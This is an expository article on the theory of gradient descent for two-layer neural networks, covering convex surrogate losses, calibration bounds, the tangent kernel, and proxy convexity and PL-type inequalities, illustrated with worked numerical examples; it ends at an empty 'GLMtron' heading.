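# Convex surrogate losses and convergence guarantees for gradient descent on two-layer neural networks

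## Two-layer networks, surrogate losses and gradient descent

A two-layer neural network feeds an input to a set of simple units, called neurons, and returns a weighted sum of their outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs on a set of examples match known answers. The usual method is gradient descent, which measures the mismatch with a loss function, computes how the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

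Descent methods have their best guarantees on convex functions. A function is convex when the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is a global minimum, so a descent method with suitable step sizes approaches the lowest value. The training loss of a neural network is not convex in the weights, yet gradient descent often drives it close to zero. Since about 2018, theorists have proved that this must happen for several kinds of two-layer network. Many of the proofs instead use convexity in the loss as a function of the network's output, in a linear approximation of the network, in a surrogate function that replaces the loss, or in the space of distributions over neurons.

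### The network and its scalings

For an input x, a list of d numbers, the network computes

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Neuron j has a vector w_j of hidden weights and an output weight a_j. It computes the inner product w_j·x, applies the activation function σ, and multiplies the result by a_j to give its contribution to the network's output. The number m of neurons is the width. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which makes a neuron active on some inputs and output zero on the rest. The leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max(cz, z) with c between 0 and 1, has slope c when z is negative, so its derivative never drops below c.

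Most theorems put a factor in front of the sum that depends on the width. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, use 1/√m. They draw the hidden weights from a standard normal distribution and set each a_j to +1 or −1 at random. With random signs, m terms of ordinary size add up to something of order √m, so the factor leaves an initial output of order one. The other common factor, 1/m, turns the network into an average over its neurons. (Frei and Gu (2022), in *Proxy Convexity*, write the sum with no factor at all and leave the scale to the output weights.)

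The choice between 1/√m and 1/m determines how far the neurons must move during training. Suppose training must change an output by 1. Under 1/√m, each of the m neurons contributes its change divided by √m, so a movement of about 1/√m per neuron is enough. At width 10,000 that is 0.01. Under 1/m, every neuron has to move by an amount of order one, however many there are. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) proved a general version in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, for smooth neurons with a factor α(m) and random initial contributions that average to zero. If mα(m) grows without limit, as it does for 1/√m, wide networks end up in the kernel regime, or lazy training, where the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout. The factor 1/m is the borderline case and leads to the mean-field limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the population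 of neurons moves.

Many proofs train only the hidden layer and keep the output weights fixed at their random signs. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) does this for its main theorem and then extends the technique to both layers. For a ReLU, |a|σ(w·x) equals σ(|a|w·x), so the hidden weights can absorb the size of an output weight, and only its sign affects what the network can represent. Training only the output weights would be easier, because f is linear in the a_j and the loss is then convex. Du and colleagues note that this can also reach zero training loss at large enough width, but the learned function is different.

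### Losses that stand in for errors

In two-class problems, the label y is +1 or −1 and the network predicts the sign of f(x). The margin z = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, so the goal is to have few examples with z ≤ 0. However, the error count is a piecewise constant function of the weights, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) notes that first-order descent methods therefore cannot minimise it. Other kinds of search do little better, because minimising the error count is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) start from this intractability in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*.

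The standard way out is a surrogate loss, a convex function ℓ of the output whose average one minimises instead. Three of them recur.

- The squared loss (f(x) − y)² equals (1 − z)² when the label is ±1. It also suits numerical targets, but it charges for being too right: a margin of 3 costs as much as a margin of −1.
- The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) falls to zero once the margin reaches 1, where it has a kink.
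- The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), also known as the binary cross-entropy, is smooth and always positive, so there is always something to gain from a larger margin.

A small average logistic loss limits the number of errors. The loss is ln 2, about 0.693, at z = 0 and grows as z decreases. So ℓ(z)/ln 2 is at least 1 on every error and positive everywhere else, and the average loss divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the fraction of errors. An average loss of 0.01 means at most 1.44% of examples are wrong. On n examples, an average loss below (ln 2)/n means there are no errors; for a thousand examples, that threshold is about 0.0007. Frei and Gu use a similar bound based on the negative derivative, −ℓ′(z) = 1/(1 + e^z). It is at least ½ on every error, so twice its average also bounds the error rate. Unlike the loss, it stays below 1 however wrong an output is.

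This bound is enough when the loss can get near zero, but it is of little use when the labels are noisy. If every input has its majority label only 70% of the time, no function can bring the expected logistic loss below 0.611. Dividing by ln 2 gives an error bound of at least 88%, even though predicting each input's majority label is wrong only 30% of the time.

Bartlett and colleagues handle noise by comparing excesses. The excess error of f is its error probability minus the lowest error probability of any (measurable) function, and the excess loss is the same difference for the expected surrogate loss. They proved that

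ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

for every f and every distribution of the data, where the function ψ depends only on the surrogate, and that no larger ψ would do. For a convex surrogate with the property defined below, ψ has a concrete meaning. Take an input whose majority label has probability (1 + θ)/2. Then ψ(θ) is the expected loss of the undecided output 0 minus the expected loss of the best output. If ψ is positive for every θ above zero, driving the expected loss to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. Surrogates with this property are classification-calibrated, and for convex ones Bartlett and colleagues found a test that takes one line: the loss must be differentiable at z = 0 and have a negative slope there.

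All three losses pass. A convex, decreasing loss can still fail. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2z) for z ≤ 0 and e^(−z) for z > 0, which has a kink at zero. At an input where the label +1 has probability 0.4, the expected loss is smallest at output 0. Small positive outputs can therefore bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, even though their sign is wrong.

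Surrogates differ in how much a given excess loss guarantees:

| Surrogate loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error when the excess loss is δ |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − z) | θ | δ |
| Squared, (1 − z)² | θ² | √δ |
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−z)) | at least θ²/2 | √(2δ) |

An excess surrogate loss of 0.005 therefore guarantees an excess error of at most 0.5% under the hinge loss and at most 10% under the logistic loss. The square root in the logistic bound comes from the loss's curvature at zero. For a small output u in the direction of the majority label, the expected loss is about ℓ(0) + θℓ′(0)u + ½ℓ″(0)u², and the best u improves on ℓ(0) by θ²ℓ′(0)²/(2ℓ″(0)), which is quadratic in θ. The hinge loss has no curvature there, so its best improvement is proportional to θ. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the square-root bounds improve when few inputs have a label probability near one half,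 which narrows the gap between the two losses.

The bounds in the 2006 theorem are relative to the best function of any kind, which a network of fixed width may never approach. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, collects bounds relative to the best member of a restricted class, including explicit ones for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. These bounds have an extra term, the minimisability gap, which is the lowest expected loss that a single member of the class attains, minus the average over inputs of the lowest loss attained when a member is chosen separately for each input. Zhong also proved, under mild assumptions, that the square-root rate is universal for smooth losses of the margin. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, have since built a convex, differentiable loss with the linear rate of the hinge. It is a straight line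 of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, with smooth curves attached outside, so it lacks the curvature at zero that causes the square-root rate. Their linear bound assumes a class that can produce any real output at every input, which networks with bounded weights cannot do.

### Convex in the output, not in the weights

This helps only if gradient descent can make the surrogate loss small. If f were linear in its weights, as in logistic regression, this would be straightforward, since a convex function of a linear function is convex. With a hidden layer, f is no longer linear in its weights, so the loss is generally not convex in them.

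The training loss of a two-layer network can be non-convex in the weights even when the loss is convex in the network's output. For example, let f(x) = σ(w₁x) + σ(w₂x), where x is a single number and σ is the ReLU, and let the label be 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The weights (1, −1) fit perfectly, because the first neuron outputs 1 at x = 1, the second outputs 1 at x = −1, and each outputs 0 on the other example. The weights (−1, 1) fit just as well with the roles exchanged. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the network outputs 0 everywhere. The squared loss per example is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, and the logistic loss goes from 0.313 up to 0.693 and back. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Every two-layer network has the symmetry that causes this. Swapping two neurons with equal output weights changes the weight vector but not the function,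 and averaging the two weight vectors makes the neurons identical.

Gradient descent can get stuck on the same problem, for example when it starts at (1, 1) with the squared loss and a small step size. Both neurons are active at x = 1, where the output of 2 is too large, so both weights shrink to ½, which makes that output correct. Both neurons stay inactive at x = −1, so small changes to the weights don't affect the output there, and it remains 0.

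Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, showed that the loss of an over-parameterised model, which has more weights than it needs to fit the n training examples, is generally not convex even close to a perfect fit. The perfect fits of such a model typically form a continuous curved surface, whereas the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, which cannot curve in this way. For example, a single linear neuron with trainable weights a and w needs aw = 1 to output 1 at x = 1. This equation describes a hyperbola, and the midpoint between any two nearby points on the hyperbola lies off it.

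Their proposition relies on second derivatives of the network with respect to its weights, so the common practice of training only the hidden layer matters. With fixed output weights, a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the hidden weights. As long as no neuron switches on or off on any training example, f is linear in them and the loss is convex. In the two-neuron example, the loss is convex around (1, −1) and around (−1, 1), and convexity fails only between them, where the neurons switch. Du and colleagues therefore spend much of their proof bounding how many neurons switch during training.

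### Gradient descent and the step size

Write w for all the trained weights together and L(w) for the training loss. Gradient descent repeats

w_(t+1) = w_t − η∇L(w_t),

where the step size η, also called the learning rate, is a positive number. For a ReLU network with the 1/√m factor and a loss ℓ(y f(x)), one example contributes to the gradient for neuron j the vector

(1/√m) · ℓ′(y f(x)) · y · a_j · x

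if the neuron is active on x, and zero if it is silent. At the kink itself the derivative does not exist, and authors fix its value by convention. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one or a few examples at a time. Gradient flow is the idealised limit of infinitely small steps, and several proofs begin there before returning to real ones.

How large the step size η can be depends on how quickly the gradient changes. A function L is β-smooth if ‖∇L(w) − ∇L(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖ for all w and v. If L has continuous second derivatives, this means that every eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, has absolute value at most β. One step of gradient descent lowers a β-smooth function by at least η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(w)‖², which is positive when η < 2/β and the gradient is not zero. If the function is also convex, a short argument uses this decrease to show convergence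 to the minimum.

The threshold is exact for quadratic functions. Along a direction with curvature a, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the iterates converge if a is below 2/η and oscillate ever more widely if it is above. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both directions converge. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the flatter direction still converges, but the error along the steeper one grows about sixfold in ten steps.

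The classical rule for general losses has the same form. As Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) state it in *Self-Stabilization*, training is stable and the loss falls at every step while the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, stays below 2/η. Theorems often require a smaller step size. For example, one of Frei and Gu's main results requires η < 1/β. The rule does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps whenever a neuron turns on or off for an example, so no finite smoothness constant β exists. Proofs for ReLU networks have to control those jumps another way.

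Practice departs from the rule more seriously. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with η = 0.01 and so a sharpness threshold of 2/η = 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, the weights began to oscillate along the most curved direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic, the loss would have continued to diverge, but here it went on to fall unevenly while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. The same happened across architectures and tasks. Small enough step sizes avoided this behavior but made training slow. In one comparison with the cross-entropy loss, a stable step size needed 3,700 iterations where a larger one needed 1,000. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability* (Long and Bartlett, 2024) describes this pattern as a frequent finding of recent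 experiments. A convergence theorem that assumes η is small enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold therefore covers a slower kind of training than practitioners usually choose. The mismatch is smaller for very wide networks, in which Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness rise less.

### The linearised network and the tangent kernel

The linearised network is the first-order approximation of f around given weights w₀, usually the initial ones: f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ⟨∇f(x; w₀), w − w₀⟩, where the gradient is with respect to the weights. For one ReLU neuron with fixed output weight, f(x) = aσ(w·x), this is a(w·x) if w₀·x > 0 and 0 if w₀·x < 0. The inputs that activate the linearised neuron therefore stay fixed as w changes, whereas those that activate the real neuron can change. The two agree on an input as long as w·x has the same sign as w₀·x. The approximation is linear in w,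 though still not in x, so any surrogate loss applied to it is convex in w. It can be badly wrong far from w₀. In the two-neuron example, the real network fits both examples at weights (−1, 1), but the network linearised at (1, −1) outputs −1 on both at those weights. The central assumption of the theorems on logistic loss is that the network linearised at initialisation can separate the two classes by a given margin.

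The tangent kernel measures how training on one example affects the output on another. It is defined as K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; w), ∇f(x′; w)⟩ for inputs x and x′, and n training examples give an n × n matrix. For one ReLU neuron it equals a²(x·x′) if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise. With half the squared error as the loss, a small gradient step on the example (x, y) changes the output at x′ by about η(y − f(x))K(x, x′). In a network with the 1/√m factor and output weights ±1, K(x, x′) is x·x′ times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. At initialisation, this fraction tends to (π − φ)/(2π) as the width grows, where φ is the angle between the inputs, so two unit vectors 60 degrees apart have a limiting kernel value of 1/6. Du and colleagues showed that under gradient flow on the squared loss, the vector u of outputs on the training set obeys du/dt = K(y − u), where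 y is now the vector of labels. In the two-neuron example at (1, −1), each training example activates a different neuron and K is the identity matrix, so both errors shrink at the same rate. At (1, 1), the entry for x = 1 is 2 and all the others are zero, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero and the error at x = −1 never changes.

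## The inequality that stands in for convexity

The textbook proof that gradient descent minimises a convex function tracks the distance between the current weights and one fixed point. It uses convexity in only one inequality. Some non-convex functions satisfy a similar inequality, and the rest of the proof works for them too. Let f(w) now stand for the function being minimised, usually the training loss, and N(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w.

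### The distance argument

Choose any fixed weights v as the reference point. Only the proof uses v, so v can be a point that nobody knows how to compute, and it need not be a minimiser. Expanding the square after one step of gradient descent gives

‖w_(t+1) − v‖² = ‖w_t − v‖² − 2η⟨∇f(w_t), w_t − v⟩ + η²‖∇f(w_t)‖².

This follows from algebra alone and holds for every differentiable f. *Convergence Rates for Deterministic and Stochastic Subgradient Methods Without Lipschitz Continuity* (2017) calls the corresponding inequality the central one in its field.

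The middle term determines whether a small step brings the weights closer to v. If f is convex, its graph lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩. Rearranged, this is

⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ ≥ f(w) − f(v).

So whenever the current loss is higher than the loss at v, the downhill direction points at least partly towards v. Suppose also that the gradient norm never exceeds G. Substituting both facts into the expansion gives

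2η(f(w_t) − f(v)) ≤ ‖w_t − v‖² − ‖w_(t+1) − v‖² + η²G².

Now add this up over T steps. Each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and the last. The last is subtracted and can be dropped. Dividing by 2ηT leaves

average of f(w_t) ≤ f(v) + ‖w_0 − v‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2,

and the smallest f(w_t) is at most the average. To get within ε of f(v), take η = ε/G² and T = ‖w_0 − v‖²/(ηε), which makes each of the two extra terms ε/2.

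For a distance of 10, a gradient bound G of 1 and ε = 0.1, the step size is 0.1 and the number of steps T is 100/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10,000. That is slow, but it can't be improved without further assumptions. Zamani and Glineur (2023) recall in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* that no method built from past gradients can guarantee an error smaller than distance × G/√T on every such function. Here that limit is 10 × 1/√10,000 = 0.1.

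The bound holds for all reference points at once, and the one that gives the smallest bound depends on how long training runs. With η still at 0.1, a point at distance 10 with loss 0.05 gives a bound of 0.15 after 10,000 steps, while a point at distance 20 with loss 0.01 gives 0.26. After 100,000 steps, the nearer point gives 0.105 and the farther one gives 0.08.

### Proxy convexity

Frei and Gu turned the single line that uses convexity into a definition. A function f is (g, h)-proxy convex if there are functions g and h of the weights such that

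⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ ≥ g(w) − h(v) for all w and v.

A convex f satisfies this with g = h = f. For any other f, the proof above goes through with g(w_t) written for f(w_t) and h(v) for f(v). If the gradient norm never exceeds G, then the same step size and number of steps guarantee

min over t < T of g(w_t) ≤ h(v) + ε.

Gradient descent works on f, but the guarantee is about g.

The small step size is needed because the term η²G² stays the same size even when the weights are nearly optimal. Frei and Gu's other version of the theorem replaces the fixed bound by one that shrinks with g, namely ‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2βg(w) for some constant β. Part of the unwanted term then cancels against g(w_t) itself. For any step size up to 1/(2β), and again T = ‖w_0 − v‖²/(ηε), the result is

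min over t < T of g(w_t) ≤ (1 + 2ηβ)h(v) + ε.

Every non-negative β-smooth function f satisfies the new assumption with g = f, because a gradient step of size 1/β lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β) and f cannot go below zero. ReLU networks can satisfy the assumption without being smooth. One example is the two-layer network with the 1/√m factor, output weights ±1, unit-norm inputs and the logistic loss. The gradient of its output with respect to the hidden weights has squared norm at most 1, and ℓ′(z)² ≤ ℓ(z), so ‖∇f‖² ≤ f. The assumption therefore holds with β = ½ and g = f, which allows a step size of 1.

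If proxy convexity also holds with a reference point at distance 10, reaching an ε of 0.1 takes 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, and reaching an ε of 0.01 takes 10,000 instead of a million. But h(v) is doubled, which matters little if h(v) is close to zero for some v.

### The proxy PL inequality

Another kind of proof needs no reference point. It rests on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz or PL inequality,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*),

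where f* is the lowest value of f and μ is positive. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is nearly optimal. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, gave a two-line proof of what follows for a β-smooth f. A step of size 1/β lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β), hence by at least μ/β times the excess loss f − f*. If μ/β is 0.01, each step removes at least 1% of the excess, and about 230 steps reduce it tenfold.

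The weights need not get closer to the minimiser at every step. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective by Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, gives a two-dimensional example, the "toilet flush" function, on which the downhill direction can point away from the solution but gradient descent still converges at the fast rate.

Frei and Gu's proxy version again replaces f by another function g, and allows for an error ξ that may never go away:

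‖∇f(w)‖^α ≥ (μ/2)(g(w) − ξ).

Their theorem assumes that f is non-negative and β-smooth and that η < 1/β. Each step then lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f‖². As long as g is above ξ + ε, the inequality keeps ‖∇f‖² above (με/2)^(2/α), so every step uses up a fixed amount of the initial loss. This can go on for at most

T = 2f(w_0) / (η(με/2)^(2/α))

steps, and by then some iterate has had g(w_t) ≤ ξ + ε. With α = 1, μ = 2, η = 0.5 and an initial loss of 0.693, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 280 steps and ε = 0.01 about 27,700.

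The network results use the exponent α = 1, which only makes sense when the proxy is something other than the function's own excess loss. Masiha, Kiyavash and Thiran (2026), in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions*, proved that if a smooth function's excess loss is everywhere at most a constant times ‖∇f‖^α, with α at least 1 and below 2, the function is constant. For α = 1, the inequality makes the gradient norm at least a constant multiple of the excess, while smoothness makes the squared gradient norm at most a constant multiple of it, so the excess is bounded. But following the gradient uphill from any point that is not a minimum would increase the excess without bound, because the inequality keeps the gradient norm above a positive constant along the way. A bounded proxy avoids this contradiction.

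The smoothness assumption also excludes networks that train both layers, even with smooth activations, because the curvature of the loss grows with the weights. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) avoids this assumption. It proves that, for smooth activations and any width, depth, data or initialisation, the smallest squared gradient norm falls to zero at the rate 1/T^(1/L) in a network with L layers, which is 1/√T for two layers. Combined with a proxy PL inequality with α = 1, this result would bring g within ε of ξ in O(1/ε⁴) steps, compared with O(1/ε²) under full smoothness.

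### Why the derivative of the logistic loss appears

For two-class problems with the logistic loss, a natural proxy is the average of −ℓ′(z_i) over the training examples, where z_i = y_i N(x_i; w) is the margin. It comes directly out of the chain rule. The norm of a vector is at least its inner product with any unit vector, so for every unit vector u

‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ (1/n) Σ −ℓ′(z_i) · y_i⟨∇N(x_i; w), u⟩.

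The last factor is the rate at which example i's margin grows as the weights move in direction u. If a single direction u raises all the margins at a rate of at least c, then ‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ c·g(w), where g is the average of −ℓ′. This is a proxy PL inequality with α = 1, μ = 2c and ξ = 0. At the initial weights, such a c is a margin by which the linearised network can separate the two classes, called the tangent margin.

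As before, the fraction of errors is at most twice the average of −ℓ′. If the average is 0.05, at most 10% of the training examples are misclassified, and with c = 0.1, a gradient norm of 0.005 or less guarantees this. With a thousand examples, an average below 0.0005 means that none are misclassified.

The proxy is also less sensitive than the loss to a few bad labels. If one example in a hundred has a margin of −20, it adds 0.2 to the average loss, so the error bound from the loss is at least 29%. The same example adds only 0.01 to the average of −ℓ′, which raises the error bound from the proxy by two percentage points.

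This argument requires the direction u, which may not exist. In the earlier two-neuron example, started at (1, 1) but now with the logistic loss, neither neuron is active at x = −1, so no direction changes the margin there to first order. Gradient descent increases both weights without bound, and the loss at x = 1 and the gradient both go to zero. The average of −ℓ′ tends to ¼, because −ℓ′ stays at ½ at x = −1. Twice this average bounds the error rate, and its limit of ½ matches the network's failure on one of its two examples.

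### Invexity, PL and PL*

At a stationary point, the gradient is zero and the standard PL inequality becomes 0 ≥ μ(f(w) − f*), so the point must be a global minimum. Invexity requires only this. A differentiable f is invex if some vector-valued function k satisfies ⟨∇f(w), k(w, v)⟩ ≥ f(w) − f(v) for all w and v. A convex f satisfies this with k(w, v) = w − v. Karimi and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Craven and Glover that a smooth function is invex exactly when all its stationary points are global minima.

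A single ReLU neuron violates this. With one training example, x = 1 with label 1, the loss is f(w) = ½(σ(w) − 1)². For every negative w, the neuron is inactive, so the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, while the loss at w = 1 is zero. The function is therefore not invex and doesn't satisfy the PL inequality. Frei and Gu make the same point with the weight vector w = 0, taking the ReLU's derivative at zero to be zero. If the neuron instead uses a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side, f satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 0.01.

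Larger networks and smoother activations do not help in general. *Nesterov acceleration in benignly non-convex landscapes* (2024) points out that networks with one hidden layer have unwanted stationary points whenever the activation is differentiable and zero at zero, as tanh is. If all the weights in both layers are zero, the gradient for each layer is zero because the other layer's weights are zero. The PL inequality over the whole weight space is a very strong condition. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, proved that an infinitely differentiable function satisfies it on all of ℝⁿ only if it has the form f* + ‖φ(w)‖², where the derivative of φ has full rank everywhere.

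One remedy is to require an inequality only on some set S of weights. The PL* inequality of Liu and colleagues is ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μf(w) for all w in S. For the squared loss, μ can be the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on S. If the inequality holds in a ball around the initial weights whose radius is a large enough multiple of the initial error divided by μ, then the ball contains weights that fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to such weights exponentially fast. The one-example neuron satisfies PL* on sets of positive weights, where f is ½(w − 1)², but violates it on any set that includes a negative weight.

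Liu and colleagues also have a relaxed form, PL*_ε, which applies only where the loss is at least ε and so covers networks that cannot fit their data exactly. This is a proxy PL inequality on S with g = f and ξ = ε. (Frei and Gu write g = f + ε, but that choice fails at a stationary point with a positive loss below ε.)

The proxy inequalities allow stationary points that are not global minima, and limit g there instead of f:

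| Condition | Inequality | What it implies where the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Invexity | ⟨∇f(w), k(w, v)⟩ ≥ f(w) − f(v) | f(w) = f* |
| PL | ½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*) | f(w) = f* |
| PL* | ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μf(w) on a set S | f(w) = 0 |
| Proxy convexity | ⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ ≥ g(w) − h(v) | g(w) ≤ h(v) for every v |
| Proxy PL | ‖∇f(w)‖^α ≥ (μ/2)(g(w) − ξ) | g(w) ≤ ξ |

### Where the work lies

Frei and Gu call the optimisation straightforward once a proxy inequality holds, and their proofs take about two pages. The hard part is finding a useful g and h. On a bounded set of weights with bounded gradients, every function is proxy convex for any bounded g if h is a large enough constant, but the theorem then gives no useful guarantee.

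*Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related condition, the α-β-condition. It has the form of proxy convexity for each example's loss f_i, with v always the minimiser of f nearest to w. The paper proves the condition for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. On any bounded set that contains the minimisers, it holds for some α ≥ 1 and β = α − 1. The distance argument then brings f near f* + (α − 1)(f* − average of the f_i*), where f_i* is the lowest loss attainable on example i alone. But a larger α makes the condition easier to satisfy and this bound worse, so the result means little without a value for α.

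Even a natural g can be small where the loss is large. For the one-example ReLU neuron and v = 1, proxy convexity holds exactly with h(v) = 0 and g(w) equal to (w − 1)² for positive w and 0 for negative w. Gradient descent started at w = −1 satisfies the theorem immediately because g = 0 there, but it never moves and its loss stays at ½. A proof for a ReLU neuron has to use the distribution of the inputs to rule this out. When g is −ℓ′, a small g automatically bounds the errors, and the hard part is proving the inequality.

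The definitions also require more than most of the network results prove. Proxy convexity must hold for all w and v. In Frei and Gu's examples, the inequality for a single ReLU neuron holds along the path of gradient descent and for one particular v. For Ji and Telgarsky's wide ReLU networks, h depends on w as well as v, and is small only while the weights stay near their initial values. The exception is a proxy PL inequality for two-layer networks with leaky activations, which holds at every w with high probability over the data. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (2022) later proved a proxy PL inequality at every step of training for a different kind of data.

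The theorems still hold under this restriction because their proofs use the inequality only at the weights that gradient descent visits. We must then show that these weights stay in the region where the inequality holds, and the distance argument helps with that too. As long as g(w_t) is above h(v) + ηG²/2, each step reduces the distance to v. So until g(w_t) reaches that target, the weights stay within ‖w_0 − v‖ of v, and therefore within 2‖w_0 − v‖ of w_0. If the reference point v is at distance 10 from w_0, it is enough to prove the inequality in the ball of radius 20 around w_0.

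In practice, networks do not always move towards their final weights in this way during training. Islamov and colleagues trained a three-layer LSTM (a recurrent network) on two text datasets and took the final weights as v. During the first part of training, ⟨∇f(w), w − v⟩ was negative, so small steps increased the distance to v. With a convex loss, this could only happen if the loss were already lower than at the end. The PL inequality would have required μ to be about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, which is far too small to explain the observed speed.

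### The best iterate and the last

Both proxy theorems bound the smallest g(w_t) seen during training, but practitioners usually keep the last weights. For convex functions, a standard way to get a guarantee for a single set of weights is to average the weights over all steps, as Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) does for stochastic gradient descent. By convexity, the loss at the averaged weights is at most the average loss over the steps. Proxy convexity doesn't guarantee this inequality for g unless g is itself convex.

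The proxy convexity proof bounds the average of g(w_t) as well as the minimum. If g is never negative, at most half of the iterates can have a g more than twice the bound, so a randomly chosen iterate is often acceptable. Picking the best iterate requires evaluating g, which is easy when g is the average of −ℓ′ but impossible when g depends on an unknown v, as it does for the single ReLU neuron.

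The last iterate can be less accurate than the best one even when f is convex. With distance 10, gradient bound 1, step size 0.1 and 10,000 steps, Zamani and Glineur's guarantee is about 0.355 for the last iterate, compared with 0.1 for the best. They constructed a function that attains their exact rate, so this loss of accuracy does occur in the worst case. A step size chosen for the last iterate reduces its guarantee to about 0.18. Their proof compares the weights with a moving reference point, a weighted average of v and earlier iterates, and uses convexity to bound f there. Under proxy convexity, the bound would instead contain h at those averages, and nothing guarantees that h is small there.

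The distinction disappears when f is β-smooth, the step size is below 2/β and g = f, because the loss then falls at every step and the last iterate is the best. With any other proxy, g can rise while f falls.

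## One neuron and a convex replacement for the squared loss

The smallest network on which to try the distance argument is a single neuron, x ↦ σ(w·x), with a known activation σ that never decreases. The labels are numbers, and an adversary may have corrupted any of them by any amount. The task is to find weights whose expected squared loss E(σ(w·x) − y)² is close to OPT, which in this section is the smallest value that any weight vector up to some fixed length attains. The reference point v is a weight vector whose loss is OPT. (Some papers halve the loss, and OPT with it.)

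*Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995) proved that even this loss can have ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima for n examples in d dimensions when σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A hundred examples in ten dimensions can therefore produce ten billion. In one dimension, an example with a very large input creates a narrow dip in the loss near w = 0. On either side of the dip, the neuron's output on that example is almost constant, so the example adds a minimum without removing the old ones. In d dimensions, placing examples on separate coordinate axes multiplies the numbers of minima along each axis.

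For a single ReLU neuron, two examples are enough to give the squared loss a local minimum that is not global. Let the label be 1 at x = 1 and ½ at x = −1. The average squared loss has a global minimum of 0.125 at w = 1 and another local minimum of 0.5 at w = −½. Gradient descent with a small step size converges to w = −½ from any negative starting point, so its final loss is four times the global minimum.

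### The matching loss

For half the squared loss on one example, the gradient is (σ(w·x) − y)σ′(w·x)x. It vanishes wherever the activation is flat, however wrong the output is. Without the factor σ′, it would be (σ(w·x) − y)x, which is the gradient of another function of the weights:

ℓ(w) = ∫₀^(w·x) (σ(r) − y) dr.

This is the matching loss. Auer and colleagues start the integral where σ equals y, which only adds a constant. The loss is convex in w for every non-decreasing σ. The integrand is non-decreasing in r, so the integral is convex in its upper limit w·x, which is linear in w. Where σ is differentiable, the Hessian is σ′(w·x)xxᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues.

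For the ReLU, the integral is

ℓ(w) = σ(w·x)²/2 − y(w·x).

The second term keeps its slope when the neuron is inactive. In the earlier one-example problem (x = 1 with label 1), gradient descent on the squared loss is stuck at w = −1. The matching loss has gradient −1 there, so gradient descent with step size ½ moves w to −½, 0, ½ and ¾, and w converges to 1.

Helmbold et al. (1995), in *Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, note that the matching loss is the squared loss for the identity activation and the cross-entropy for the logistic activation. Logistic regression is convex because its loss is a matching loss. With a ReLU, however, the matching loss is a substitute for the squared loss, and the two may have different minimisers.

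### GLMtron

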